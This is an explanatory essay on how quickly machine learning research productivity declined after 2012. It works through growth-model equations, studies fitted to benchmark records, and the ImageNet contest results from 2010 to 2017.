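# How quickly research productivity in machine learning declined after 2012

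## Background: what changed in 2012 and what research productivity means

Research productivity in machine learning is the proportional rate at which the field's methods improve, divided by the research effort spent on improving them. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2012 deep learning, a family of methods that trains neural networks with many layers, beat the established approaches to image recognition by a wide margin, and much of the field soon adopted it. Methods improved quickly for some years afterwards, but the number of people working on them also grew quickly, so improvement per researcher may have been falling even while the headline results were at their best. Any estimate of how fast it fell needs a measure of progress and a measure of effort, and both are open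 to dispute.

### ImageNet, AlexNet and the idea of a reset

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose builders set out to cover most of the nouns in English. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of it. Entrants trained their programs on more than a million labelled photographs, then used them to label new test images whose correct labels the organisers withheld. The classification task had 1,000 categories, compared with 20 in PASCAL VOC, the contest that had set the earlier standard. The task stayed much the same from year to year, so the winning scores can serve as a record of progress.

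Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest with a deep neural network now called AlexNet. AlexNet learned its features from the photographs, whereas earlier winners had fed hand-designed features into comparatively simple classifiers. It won by more than 10 percentage points, according to *Is the Era of Deep Learning Coming to an End?*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review analysis by the software company Dogtown Media. The analysis tracked the words in 16,625 abstracts of artificial-intelligence papers and found that neural networks gained popularity from the early 2010s. One researcher told the magazine that this was an old pattern in which techniques compete for years, then "a switch flips" and everyone converges on one of them. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats the years after AlexNet as a paradigm shift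 and examines how researchers who persisted with their topics could lose impact during it.

The 2012 reset is the hypothesis that the arrival of deep learning made improvements in machine learning easy to find again. The intuition is that a field that has just converged on a new technique has many obvious things left to try with it. But those easy ideas can run out. At an IEEE talk reported by The Next Platform, the speaker said that the low-hanging fruit in deep learning was already gone and that the remaining work was incremental, suitable for doctoral students but a poor bet for a start-up without a good application. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more pessimistic. In *Deep Learning*, he credited papers such as the AlexNet one with having "reignited" the field, then asked what it had discovered in the five years since. Remarks like these come from people close to the work, but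 they don't measure how much effort each discovery took.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) consider a general version of the same hypothesis, in which research runs into diminishing returns within every product line but growth continues because new lines keep arriving (steam power, then electric power, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor). They find that research productivity in the United States economy as a whole still fell by more than 5% a year on average from the 1930s, despite the new lines. That result does not settle the matter for a single field, where one major new line could dominate a decade.

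Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that researchers were finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, because some algorithms only work at scales nobody had tried before. If so, 2012 was one of several times when the supply of easy improvements was replenished, and growing computing power caused much of the progress that a reset hypothesis would credit to deep learning.

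### The law of motion for ideas

To separate these accounts one needs a model of how effort turns into progress. The standard one goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as how efficiently an image classifier uses computing power. If its growth rate is 0.5, A is rising at a continuous rate of 50% a year. I is research input, usually a count of researchers, authors or papers. The constant θ (theta) sets how easy it is to make progress in the area overall.

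The exponent β (beta) measures the fishing-out effect, which is how much harder each further proportional improvement becomes as the technology advances. With β = 0.3, doubling A cuts the growth a given team can produce by about 19%. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding, which economists also call "stepping on toes". When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth at that moment. When λ is 0.5, it raises growth by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or the additional people are less suited to the research.

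In many older growth models, β = 0 and λ = 1, so a constant number of researchers keeps a technology growing at a constant rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this hypothesis and rejected it in almost every case they examined.

Part of the literature writes the same law in terms of absolute gains. Multiplying both sides by A gives the amount added to A per year as θ · A^φ · I^λ, where φ (phi) is 1 − β. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, says he switches between the two notations. Each makes a different fact easy to see. The exponent φ is the net result of two opposing effects of past discoveries. If φ is above 0, past discoveries on balance make researchers better at adding to the technology, which Jones, in *Growth and Ideas*, calls "standing on shoulders". If φ is below 0, they make new discoveries harder on balance, and he compares research to fishing in a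 pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

Standing on shoulders and fishing out can therefore coexist. If β = 0.3, then φ = 0.7, and when A doubles, the same researchers add 62% more to it per year in absolute terms because of earlier work. They would have to add 100% more to keep up the old proportional rate, so proportional growth slows. Proportional gains get harder whenever β is above 0, but absolute gains get harder only when β is above 1. Jones estimates that β is around 3 for the American economy, which puts φ at around −2.

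It is fair to question whether research productivity should be judged by proportional growth. An OECD essay gives the example of crop yields, where constant research effort brought constant absolute increases, which some readers don't consider a decline. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why the proportional standard "should be the benchmark". Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose the definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The proportional standard suits software better than crop yields because practitioners usually describe efficiency in multiples. They count halving the computation for a task as the same achievement whether the task initially needed a thousand machines or ten.

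### How productivity falls, and why high returns can go with it

Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by I. Put the law of motion in the numerator, and it becomes

research productivity = θ · A^(−β) · I^(λ−1)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: ln θ − β · ln A − (1 − λ) · ln I. Now let time pass. The term in θ is constant and drops out, ln A rises at the rate g_A, the growth rate of the technology, and ln I rises at the rate g_I, the growth rate of research input. Research productivity therefore declines at the rate

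β · g_A + (1 − λ) · g_I

The term β · g_A represents fishing out and is larger when the technology improves faster. The other term represents crowding, which depends on how fast people join the field.

Suppose a field's technology grows at g_A = 0.5 and its research input at g_I = 0.3, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Fishing out contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and crowding contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Research productivity therefore declines at a continuous rate of 0.30, or about 26% a year. Technology keeps growing at the same rate because the growing workforce makes up for the fall in each researcher's productivity.

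The half-life of research productivity is the time it takes to drop by half. For a continuous rate of decline, the half-life is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, so a rate of 0.30 a year gives 2.3 years. For an ordinary annual percentage, it is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − d), where d is the yearly fall as a fraction. The two formulas give similar results for slow declines, and the 5.3% a year that Bloom and colleagues find for the American economy gives 13 years either way. The difference is larger for steep declines. A continuous rate of 0.30 equals an annual fall of about 26%, and dividing 0.693 by 0.26 would give 2.7 years instead of 2.3.

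The returns to research effort, r, are a separate quantity, equal to λ/β. In steady growth the right-hand side of the law must stay constant, so λ · g_I = β · g_A, and r also equals g_A / g_I. In the example, r is 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. Forethought explains r as the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.67, each doubling of the technology takes about 1.5 times as much research as the one before it, so ideas are getting harder to find, but more slowly than the technology is improving.

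So a field can lose a quarter of its research productivity every year and still have high returns. In a slower field, input might also grow at 0.3 a year with λ also at 0.5, but with β at 3 and the technology improving at only 0.05 a year. Its research productivity would decline at 3 × 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.30 a year, the same rate as in the first field. Research productivity has a half-life of 2.3 years in both fields, but r is 1.67 in the first and 0.17 in the second.

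When progress is steady, the numerator of research productivity is constant and the denominator grows at g_I, so productivity must fall at g_I whatever the value of β. A steep fall on its own may therefore reflect little more than many people joining the field. Semiconductors are the standard example. Bloom and colleagues estimate a lower β for them than for any of their other cases, yet research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole because research effort on chips grew so fast.

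The distinction also matters for forecasts, because r has a critical threshold at 1 and research productivity has no comparable threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a scenario in which AI systems do all the research on their own software with a fixed stock of computing power. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

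The growth rates of A and I are not enough to determine how much of the decline comes from fishing out and how much from crowding. If the example used λ = 1 and β = 0.6 instead, g_A, g_I, r and the yearly fall in productivity would all stay the same, but fishing out would account for the whole fall. Erdil and colleagues calculate that identifying θ, β and λ takes at least four observations of A together with the input series, and more if the data are noisy. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, mainly because they measure input as research spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to less talented, and so lower-paid, researchers. Most work on machine learning has to rely on counts of authors or papers, which lack this correction.

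Output per researcher may also fall for reasons unrelated to the stock of ideas. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may be shifting towards "defensive" research to protect their market position. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes altogether the inference that low productivity means ideas are scarce. In the law of motion, such a cause would look like crowding, fishing out or a falling θ, depending on what it was correlated with.

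### Where a new paradigm could enter the equation

Anyone who claims that deep learning reset the field has to say which term of the law it changed. It could have raised θ, restarted the field at a low A, or changed β. These changes have different effects, which are easiest to see by supposing that a new paradigm arrives in the example field while research input keeps growing at 0.3.

If θ doubles, every researcher immediately becomes twice as productive and growth jumps from 0.5 to 1.0. Growth then drifts back towards 0.5, because A is rising faster and fishing out has a stronger effect. Jones gives a formula for how long the growth rate takes to return halfway to its steady value: ln((g₀ + g\*) / g₀) / (β · g\*), where g₀ is the growth rate just after the change and g\* is the steady rate. Here that is ln 1.5 / 0.15, or 2.7 years. Research productivity also doubles at first, then declines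 by 36% a year instead of 26%. A genuine reset would therefore be followed by an unusually steep fall, so the steepness alone would not be evidence against a reset.

A fresh start means that the new paradigm is a separate technology with its own A, which starts near the bottom of its range. This is the case of the new product line, or the unfished pond in Jones's picture. If A restarts at a tenth of its old value, growth also doubles, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. Growth then follows the same path as after a doubling of θ, so we can't distinguish the two from growth rates alone. Unlike a doubling of θ, a fresh start brings no advantage when β is 0, because earlier discoveries don't make later ones harder in that case.

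A lower β raises growth gradually. If β halves to 0.15, with A scaled to equal 1 at the moment of the change, growth climbs from 0.5 towards 1.0 with no initial jump. It covers half the distance in a little over seven years and stays higher for as long as research input keeps growing. This is the only case in which r changes, rising from 1.67 to 3.33. Epoch AI makes the same distinction, saying that θ affects only the degree of long-run growth, while r can change its kind.

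| What the new paradigm changes | Growth rate at once | Growth rate in the long run | Yearly fall in research productivity at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 26% |
| θ doubles | 1.00 | 0.50 | 36% |
| A restarts at a tenth of its old value | 1.00 | 0.50 | 36% |
| β halves | 0.50 | 1.00 | 20% |
| A doubles at a stroke, all else equal | 0.41 | 0.50 | 24% |

The last row is a reason for caution in interpreting AlexNet. A new method can raise the level of a technology without making later improvements any easier, and under the law of motion such a leap makes the next proportional gain harder to get. Erdil and colleagues show a leap of this kind in Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. AlexNet's 2012 margin on ImageNet was also such a leap. It shows that deep learning was better than earlier methods,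 but the reset hypothesis is about how much research effort the later improvements took.

In practice, research input would also grow faster than before, because a new paradigm draws people in. Open-source software made entry easier still, and *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* describes how these frameworks dramatically expanded the set of people who could use machine learning effectively. Any influx of newcomers makes measured research productivity fall faster than the table shows, in addition to any decline from fishing out.

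### Choosing what to count

Applying this to data requires a measure of A. Raw benchmark accuracy is unsuitable because it cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing at a constant proportional rate. Gains in percentage points are also misleading. Raising a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 95% halves its errors, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%, though the first gain is five points and the second is one.

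Log odds, the natural logarithm of accuracy divided by error, put such gains on a common scale. They rise from ln(90/10), or 2.20, at 90% accuracy to 2.94 at 95%, a gain of 0.75 before rounding. From 98% to 99%, they rise from 3.89 to 4.60, a gain of 0.70. The two steps are nearly equal on this scale, which stretches differences near both 0% and 100%. If A is the odds, the yearly rise in log odds is the growth rate g_A, and the law of motion applies directly.

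That last step is an assumption. Erdil and colleagues propose testing a measure of A by asking whether exponentially growing input should eventually make it grow exponentially, and it is not obvious that the odds of a correct label behave that way. The main alternative is to fix a level of accuracy and track how much computing power it takes to reach it. This gives a natural multiple, but only for that level of accuracy on that benchmark. Erdil and colleagues find neither this approach nor a statistical model of performance completely satisfactory, but prefer either to having no measure.

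Input may be the harder measure to choose. One could count only the people who train deep networks for image recognition, or everyone who publishes on machine learning. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. Research productivity in a steadily advancing field falls at the rate at which input grows, so the choice of count can determine the measured decline. If the narrow count grew at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and the broad one at 0.2, the same record of progress would show productivity falling by 45% a year or by 18%. Neither count includes the computing power used for experiments, which was also growing and may account for some of the improvements attributed to researchers.

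## Growth models fitted to benchmark scores

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, applies a growth model of this kind to machine learning. Besiroglu collected results on 93 benchmarks, mostly in computer vision (software that interprets images) and language processing, and used publications to measure research input. Research productivity declined by 4% to 26%, depending on the subfield and the version of the model.

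Taken as annual rates, declines of 4% and 26% give research productivity half-lives of about 17 years and 2.3 years. After eight years, a researcher would achieve 72% of the proportional improvement that one achieved at the start if the rate were 4%, and 9% if it were 26%. Bloom and colleagues found a half-life of 13 years for the American economy, which is inside this range, so the lowest estimates would make machine learning a fairly ordinary field.

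### Crowding and the help from earlier work

In Besiroglu's estimates, crowding outweighs the help that researchers get from earlier discoveries. To see what this requires, take the law of motion in its absolute form and divide by the number of researchers. Each researcher adds θ · A^φ · I^(λ−1) to the technology per year, and this amount grows at the rate

φ · g_A − (1 − λ) · g_I

The first term is the help from earlier work and the second is crowding. In the earlier example, where g_A = 0.5, g_I = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3 (so φ = 0.7), earlier work contributes 0.35 a year and crowding takes away 0.15. Each researcher therefore adds more to the technology every year in absolute terms, even though research productivity falls by 26% a year. In a second field, g_I is still 0.3 but λ is 0.4, β is 0.8 and the technology grows at only 0.15. Research productivity falls by the same 26%, but earlier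 work contributes only 0.03 and crowding takes away 0.18, so each researcher's absolute contribution shrinks too.

Crowding could be severe in benchmark research. *Position* (2024), which urges the field to publish its failures, describes specialised subfields in which people work on the same problems and arrive at similar methods. Most attempts fail and few of the failures are published, so other groups spend time and computing power on ideas that somebody has already tried.

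Leaderboards add to the problem because only the best entry sets the record. Suppose that several teams work on a benchmark independently and that their gains follow an exponential distribution, with many small gains and few large ones. The expected best gain is 2.9 times the average with ten teams and 3.6 times with 20. Doubling the number of teams therefore raises progress by only 23%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.3, even though no team has run out of ideas.

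Scores also have a ceiling, and part of a measured decline may come from approaching it. Besiroglu therefore considers a counterfactual that removes the effect of nearing perfect scores. How well such a correction works depends on where the true ceiling is. Suppose that mistakes in a benchmark's labels limit a good classifier to 98%. A new method that raises accuracy from 95% to 96.5% then eliminates half of the avoidable errors. Ordinary log odds, which assume a ceiling of 100%, rise by 0.37, while log odds calculated with the true ceiling rise by 0.71. A correction that assumes a ceiling of 100% would therefore miss about half of this improvement and understate research productivity.

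### Gains measured paper by paper

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied how much deep learning research depends on computing power as opposed to people. They assembled 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for either ImageNet classification or object detection on MS COCO, a collection of 328,000 images in which a program has to locate objects as well as name them.

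For each model, they calculated the gain in log odds over a baseline, the median performance of the models used for comparison in the literature of the time. They estimated the computing power used in the final training run from the model's design or from the hardware and training time. To measure team quality, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference, mostly from its authors' records. They constrained the network to compress all the author information it used into one number, which they took as the team's "human capital".

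The regression then has the form

ln(gain) = period effect + a · ln(team quality) + b · ln(compute) + controls

The controls are whether a model used extra training data and whether it was a reimplementation of earlier work. The coefficients a and b are elasticities, so if b is 0.14, 1% more compute is associated with a 0.14% larger gain. Some versions add a time trend, measured in years from 2012. The table gives the results with the trend included and standard errors in brackets.

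| Task | Observations | Compute | Team quality | Trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.140 (0.029) | 0.350 (0.085) | 0.051 (0.014) |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.253 (0.090) | 0.319 (0.158) | 0.013 (0.030) |
| Both | 136 | 0.176 (0.017) | 0.298 (0.076) | 0.032 (0.004) |

Without the trend, the image-classification elasticities are somewhat lower, at 0.111 for compute and 0.246 for team quality. With the trend included, doubling compute is associated with a gain about 10% larger, and doubling the team-quality score with a gain about 27% larger. The 27% figure is harder to interpret because human capital has no natural unit, so a doubled score does not mean a team twice as good.

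Besiroglu and colleagues find that compute in the most compute-intensive image classifiers doubled roughly every 8.7 months, though with a very wide margin of error. At a compute elasticity of 0.14, that growth alone would have increased the gain from a paper using the most compute by about 14% a year. Models that measure research input only in publications include this increase in research productivity. If compute counts as an input, research productivity fell faster than those models show.

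### Does the positive trend contradict the dissertation?

The trend of 0.051 means that, for a given team quality and amount of compute, the typical gain of an image-classification paper grew by about 5% a year, an apparent rise in research productivity. The law of motion implies that a team with fixed inputs should see its gains shrink at the rate β · g_A as the technology advances. If the technology grew at 0.5 a year, a trend of +0.051 would imply a β of about −0.1, meaning that improvements were getting slightly easier to find.

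But the regression has no term for the number of competing teams. Suppose 20 teams each beat the year's baseline by 0.20 in log odds, but their ideas overlap so much that the field as a whole advances by 0.30. A year later, 26 teams each beat the new baseline by 0.21, and the field again advances by 0.30. The gain per paper has risen by 5%, while research productivity has fallen by 23%. Both results can be correct if most of the decline comes from crowding, which is the stronger force in the dissertation.

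The choice of baseline could also produce the trend. A paper's gain over its baseline includes other people's discoveries since the baseline appeared. If the best log odds on ImageNet rise by the same amount every year and each new paper just matches the best, a paper's measured gain is the yearly rise multiplied by the age of its baseline. A trend of 0.051 enlarges gains by a factor of 1.58 over the nine years from 2012 to 2021. The typical baseline's age would only have to rise from 12 to 19 months over that period to produce the whole trend, with no change in how hard improvements were to find. This would happen if researchers kept comparing their work with a few famous older models.

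It is also unclear what the trend coefficient measures. Besiroglu and colleagues list it alongside period effects, and their periods are normally years. A separate effect for each year absorbs all changes from one year to the next, including fishing out. A trend estimated together with these effects can reflect only differences among papers from the same year. If those papers face the same yearly baseline, a December paper will tend to show a larger gain than a January paper because it can build on most of a year's additional progress. The evidence on fishing out would then be in the yearly effects.

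The trend is reasonably stable for image classification, at 0.065, 0.052 and 0.042 with periods of 6, 12 and 18 months. For object detection it ranges from −0.014 to 0.054 and is close to zero with yearly periods. The sample is also biased. It includes only models with enough published detail to estimate their compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that researchers publish this detail more often for large or record-setting models. The regression also excludes papers that failed to beat their baseline, because a negative gain has no logarithm.

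The 2022 regressions are good evidence that compute and strong teams are associated with larger gains. They are weak evidence about whether ideas were getting harder to find, so they do not overturn the dissertation.

### An index that keeps adding benchmarks

A field-wide measure might avoid the problem of baselines. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built one from the records of Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from machine learning papers. They treat each combination of a task and a dataset as a separate measure of performance, which gave them 8,858 measures as of November 2024. Their Aggregate State of the Art index grows at a roughly constant exponential rate of 26% to 32% a year, with no sign of a slowdown, and doubles about every 2.5 to 3 years.

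The index's components change over time, like those of a stock-market index. To calculate the index's growth for a given day, Douglas and Verstyuk average the proportional improvements on benchmarks with a new record, giving more weight to benchmarks with many past entries. They multiply this average by the number of new records and divide by the number of benchmarks that joined the database during the previous year. They chose the one-year window so that obsolete benchmarks would not reduce the index's growth forever.

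An index built this way can grow steadily even if progress on every benchmark stops. Suppose researchers set three records on each new benchmark soon after it appears, raising its score by 10%, 4% and 1%, and then never raise it again. Each new benchmark contributes a total of 15%. Because the formula divides by the number of new benchmarks, the index would grow indefinitely by about 16% a year (15% compounded daily), whether researchers create 100 or 1,000 benchmarks a year. This ignores the extra weight for busy benchmarks.

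The index's growth rate depends partly on how many benchmarks researchers introduce. New benchmarks raise growth by adding room for improvement, but they also lower it by increasing the number the formula divides by. If researchers introduced half as many benchmarks in one year while setting the same records on existing ones, the index would grow twice as fast that year.

Most of those tests have short histories. Only 1,106 of the 8,858 combinations have at least ten entries. A 2022 survey by Ott and colleagues, cited in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), found that only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks with any reported result had results from three or more points in time. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), models master a benchmark's easy items first, so the share of items that can still distinguish good systems from better ones shrinks as the benchmark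 ages. Models exceeded human scores on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its introduction. Since researchers replace tests that no longer distinguish between systems with harder ones, much of the growth in an index that follows them comes from the early years of each benchmark, when scores rise quickly.

This is a reasonable way to measure progress across a field, because designing a harder test and then doing well on it is a real achievement. It also resembles the argument that growth continues because new product lines keep arriving. But it measures the progress of the whole field, while the dissertation is about how much each researcher achieves. Since the index grows steadily, research productivity measured with it falls as fast as the number of researchers rises.

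Douglas and Verstyuk explain the growth with a production function in which output is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.2 and labour raised to the power 0.8. They took the exponents from the share of payroll in the American research industry rather than fitting them to the benchmark data. Computing power doubles every two years, so it contributes 0.2 × 0.347 = 0.069 a year to the growth of output, enough to double output every ten years. This matches the long-run growth of papers and patents on artificial intelligence but is much too slow to explain the growth of the index.

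They suggest that AI computing power grew faster than their figures for the whole computing sector. The compute used to train milestone models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. If total AI compute grew as fast, it would contribute 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.277 a year and double output every 2.5 years, which would account for the index without any contribution from people.

However, people did join the field. If the number of AI researchers grew at, say, 0.2 a year, labour should have added another 0.16 to the index's growth. The index would have grown more slowly than its inputs implied, so the unexplained productivity term in the production function would have to fall by 15% to 19% a year. Douglas and Verstyuk do not find such a fall because they measure labour by American employment of computer systems analysts and computer scientists, a far broader group. Their steady index is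 therefore compatible with a steep decline in what each AI researcher contributes.

### How successive records shrink

Seeing diminishing returns directly requires following a single benchmark from one record to the next. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, did this with 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, also from Papers With Code, up to November 2021. They had first studied speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game fastest, because it has far more records. The machine learning benchmark with the most improvements in their data has only 13.

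In a growth model fitted to 254 benchmarks with at least four records each, the typical gain in log odds is proportional to the record number raised to the power −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.46). Each doubling of the record number therefore cuts the gain by about a third, and the tenth improvement is about 27% as large as the first. A typical first improvement would raise a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 83.2%, while an improvement the size of a typical tenth would raise it from 80% to only 80.9%.

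Because the gains are measured in log odds, the shrinkage is more than an effect of counting in percentage points. It is only an average, though. At any given record number, the middle 95% of improvements vary in size by a factor of about 54, and Erdil and Sevilla estimate that roughly one improvement in 50 is ten times larger than recent ones.

The result is expressed in terms of record number, so the yearly decline also depends on the time between records. Erdil and Sevilla observe that this time is either constant or grows slowly. If it is constant and the number of researchers is too, research productivity on a benchmark of age τ years declines at a continuous rate of 0.57/τ. It falls by about 25% a year when the benchmark is two years old, 11% when it is five and 6% when it is ten. These rates happen to cover most of the range in Besiroglu's dissertation. Any growth in the number of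 researchers would make the decline faster.

In this model, research productivity on a benchmark has no single half-life. It declines steeply at first and then gradually, so an estimate depends on how old the sampled benchmarks are. When researchers move to a new benchmark, they return to large early gains and the steep decline that follows. An index that keeps adding new benchmarks can therefore grow steadily even as the gains on each one shrink.

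Whether the gains ever run out depends on how quickly they shrink from one record to the next. If they shrink as a power of the record number with an exponent between −1 and 0, their sum grows without limit and the error can approach zero. If the exponent is below −1, or if the gains shrink by a constant percentage each time, the sum converges and progress stops short of perfection. Erdil and Sevilla infer from their exponent of −0.57 that machine learning benchmarks were on the whole far from saturation in 2021. They consider speedrun records closer to their limits, based on an exponent of −0.93 for the first 50 records.

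Erdil and Sevilla could not tell from their data whether improvements shrink according to a power law or by a constant percentage. When they forecast the final improvement on each benchmark, the average error was 16.9% for the power law, 17.3% for the constant percentage decline and 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. Both models imply diminishing returns, but they differ on whether a benchmark has a limit short of perfection. Erdil and Sevilla suspect that most benchmarks have some error that no method can remove, in which case improvements should shrink more quickly as scores approach that limit.

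With constant research input and β above 0, the law of motion predicts that the growth rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, equivalent to an exponent of −1 if records come at regular intervals. With exponentially growing input, the growth rate levels off. An exponent of −0.57 lies between these cases, so the law could explain it if research input was growing while easy ideas ran out. Yet when Erdil and Sevilla fitted the law directly to speedrunning records, the fit was poor enough to make them doubt this explanation. They did not report the same test for machine learning, but the result is a reason not to read too much into the parameters of any one model.

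### What the fits cannot separate

All these estimates are limited because research input and performance rose together. Erdil and colleagues show that if performance (A) and research input (I) both grow exponentially, their logarithms are perfectly correlated, and a regression can recover only the ratio λ/β, not the balance between fishing out and crowding.

Even an imperfect correlation between scores and research input can make the two exponents hard to separate, because a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − ρ². In the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used, the corresponding correlation is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations carry about as much information as three. Deep learning has a much shorter history. Pooling many benchmarks, as Besiroglu did in 2020, helps to the extent that scores and research input rose at different times in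 different subfields, but much of machine learning boomed at once.

Erdil and colleagues based their own estimate for computer vision on a single observation of progress, which was that algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months on average between 2012 and 2022. For research input, they counted researchers who had published papers that a bibliographic database tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Using deliberately vague prior assumptions about the parameters, they estimated the returns to research effort, r, at 1.44, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The separate exponents remained almost unknown, with ranges of 0.22 to 4.05 for β and 0.29 to 6.02 for λ. Low values of λ mean severe crowding, and values above 1 mean that additional researchers make one another more productive. The dissertation's conclusion about crowding is a claim about λ, which this fit barely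 constrains.

The estimate also shows that high returns to research effort (r) can accompany a steep fall in research productivity. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of authors gives 1.45, nearly the same as the estimated r. Efficiency doubled every nine months, a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, so the number of authors must have grown at about 0.64 a year. If progress was steady, research productivity fell at that same rate, which is 47% a year, or a half-life of 1.1 years. This is far steeper than anything in the dissertation's range, although r is probably above 1. The count of authors is narrow and started from a low base in 2012. A similar calculation for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, gives a fall of 37% a year between 2015 and 2019, with an r of about 1.6.

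Even the ratio can be wrong when growth is not steady. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of efficiency and a daily count of its developers' tests. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and the ratio of these rates suggests an r of 2.4. Their full statistical fit put r below 1, at 0.83, with β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39. At the average growth rates, these exponents imply that efficiency growth was slowing by about 16% a year, whereas the simple ratio assumes steady growth. No comparable daily series exists for the vision estimate, which rests on one average over ten years.

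Erdil and colleagues also ran a more basic test of whether the chosen measure of input has any detectable effect on progress. They compared each fit with a version in which λ is zero, so the number of researchers makes no difference. They could reject that version for Stockfish (p = 0.004) but not for the American economy (p = 0.13). They could not make this comparison for computer vision because they had only one observation per field.

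Researchers tend to move into areas that look promising, as they did after AlexNet, and this can bias estimates of crowding. If they arrive just when improvements are easy to find, a fitted model understates crowding because it attributes gains from the easy ideas to the newcomers. It overstates crowding if they arrive a few years late, when progress is slowing because the easy ideas have run out. The usual remedy is to find a variable that changes the number of researchers without otherwise affecting the pace of discovery. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish and found none that had enough data and a plausible enough case for using it.

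## The ImageNet record and the limits of its test set

ImageNet should be one of the easier places to see a decline in research productivity, because researchers competed on the same classification data from 2012 until the contest closed in 2017. Over those years the winning error fell from 16.4% to 2.3%. The winners' log odds of a correct classification rose by about 0.53 a year until December 2015 and by 0.30 a year after that. But a test can become less informative with repeated use, and several teams have since re-examined ImageNet's photographs and labels to check how reliable its scores are.

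### The contest from 2010 to 2017

Entrants named five categories for each of 100,000 test photographs, and an answer counted as correct if the official label was among the five. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that this top-5 rule compensates for incomplete labels. Each photograph has only one label, so a picture of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled "strawberry", and a program that named the apple first would be marked wrong if only its first answer counted. In the early contests they also calculated top-1 error, but they dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order.

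The table shows the lowest classification error among entries that used only the supplied training data. Russakovsky and colleagues give the errors up to 2014, and ImageNet's official result pages give the later ones. The entry counts cover all of a year's tasks together and come from the organisers' closing presentation, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

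| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Log odds | Gain | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | 0.93 | | 35 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 1.06 | 0.12 | 15 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 1.63 | 0.57 | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 2.02 | 0.39 | 81 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.66% | 2.64 | 0.62 | 123 |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | 3.57% | 3.30 | 0.66 | 157 |
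| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 3.48 | 0.18 | 172 |
| 2017 | Momenta and University of Oxford | 2.25% | 3.77 | 0.29 | 115 |

The usual summary of the deep learning years is therefore correct: the gain was 0.4 to 0.7 in each contest from 2012 to 2015 and 0.2 to 0.3 in 2016 and 2017. The gain in 2011, before deep learning, was only 0.12. Some secondary accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but ImageNet (2012) lists that figure for a version that used extra training images, so it doesn't belong in this series.

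The first two gains are less reliable than the others because the organisers changed some of the categories in 2011 and again in 2012. A comparison within 2012 avoids this problem. The runner-up that year used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The whole 2012 gain of 0.57 therefore came from one team's entry, AlexNet.

The later contests were also closer together than the table suggests. ImageNet released the full 2012 results on 13 October 2012, the 2015 results on 10 December 2015 (ImageNet, 2015), the 2016 results on 26 September 2016 (ImageNet, 2016) and the last results on 17 July 2017 (ImageNet, 2017). Entrants in 2016 and 2017 therefore had less than ten months between one set of results and the next. Based on these dates, the rate of progress fell by 44% after 2015, from 0.53 to 0.30 a year. If the contests were treated as exactly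 a year apart, the fall would be 57%.

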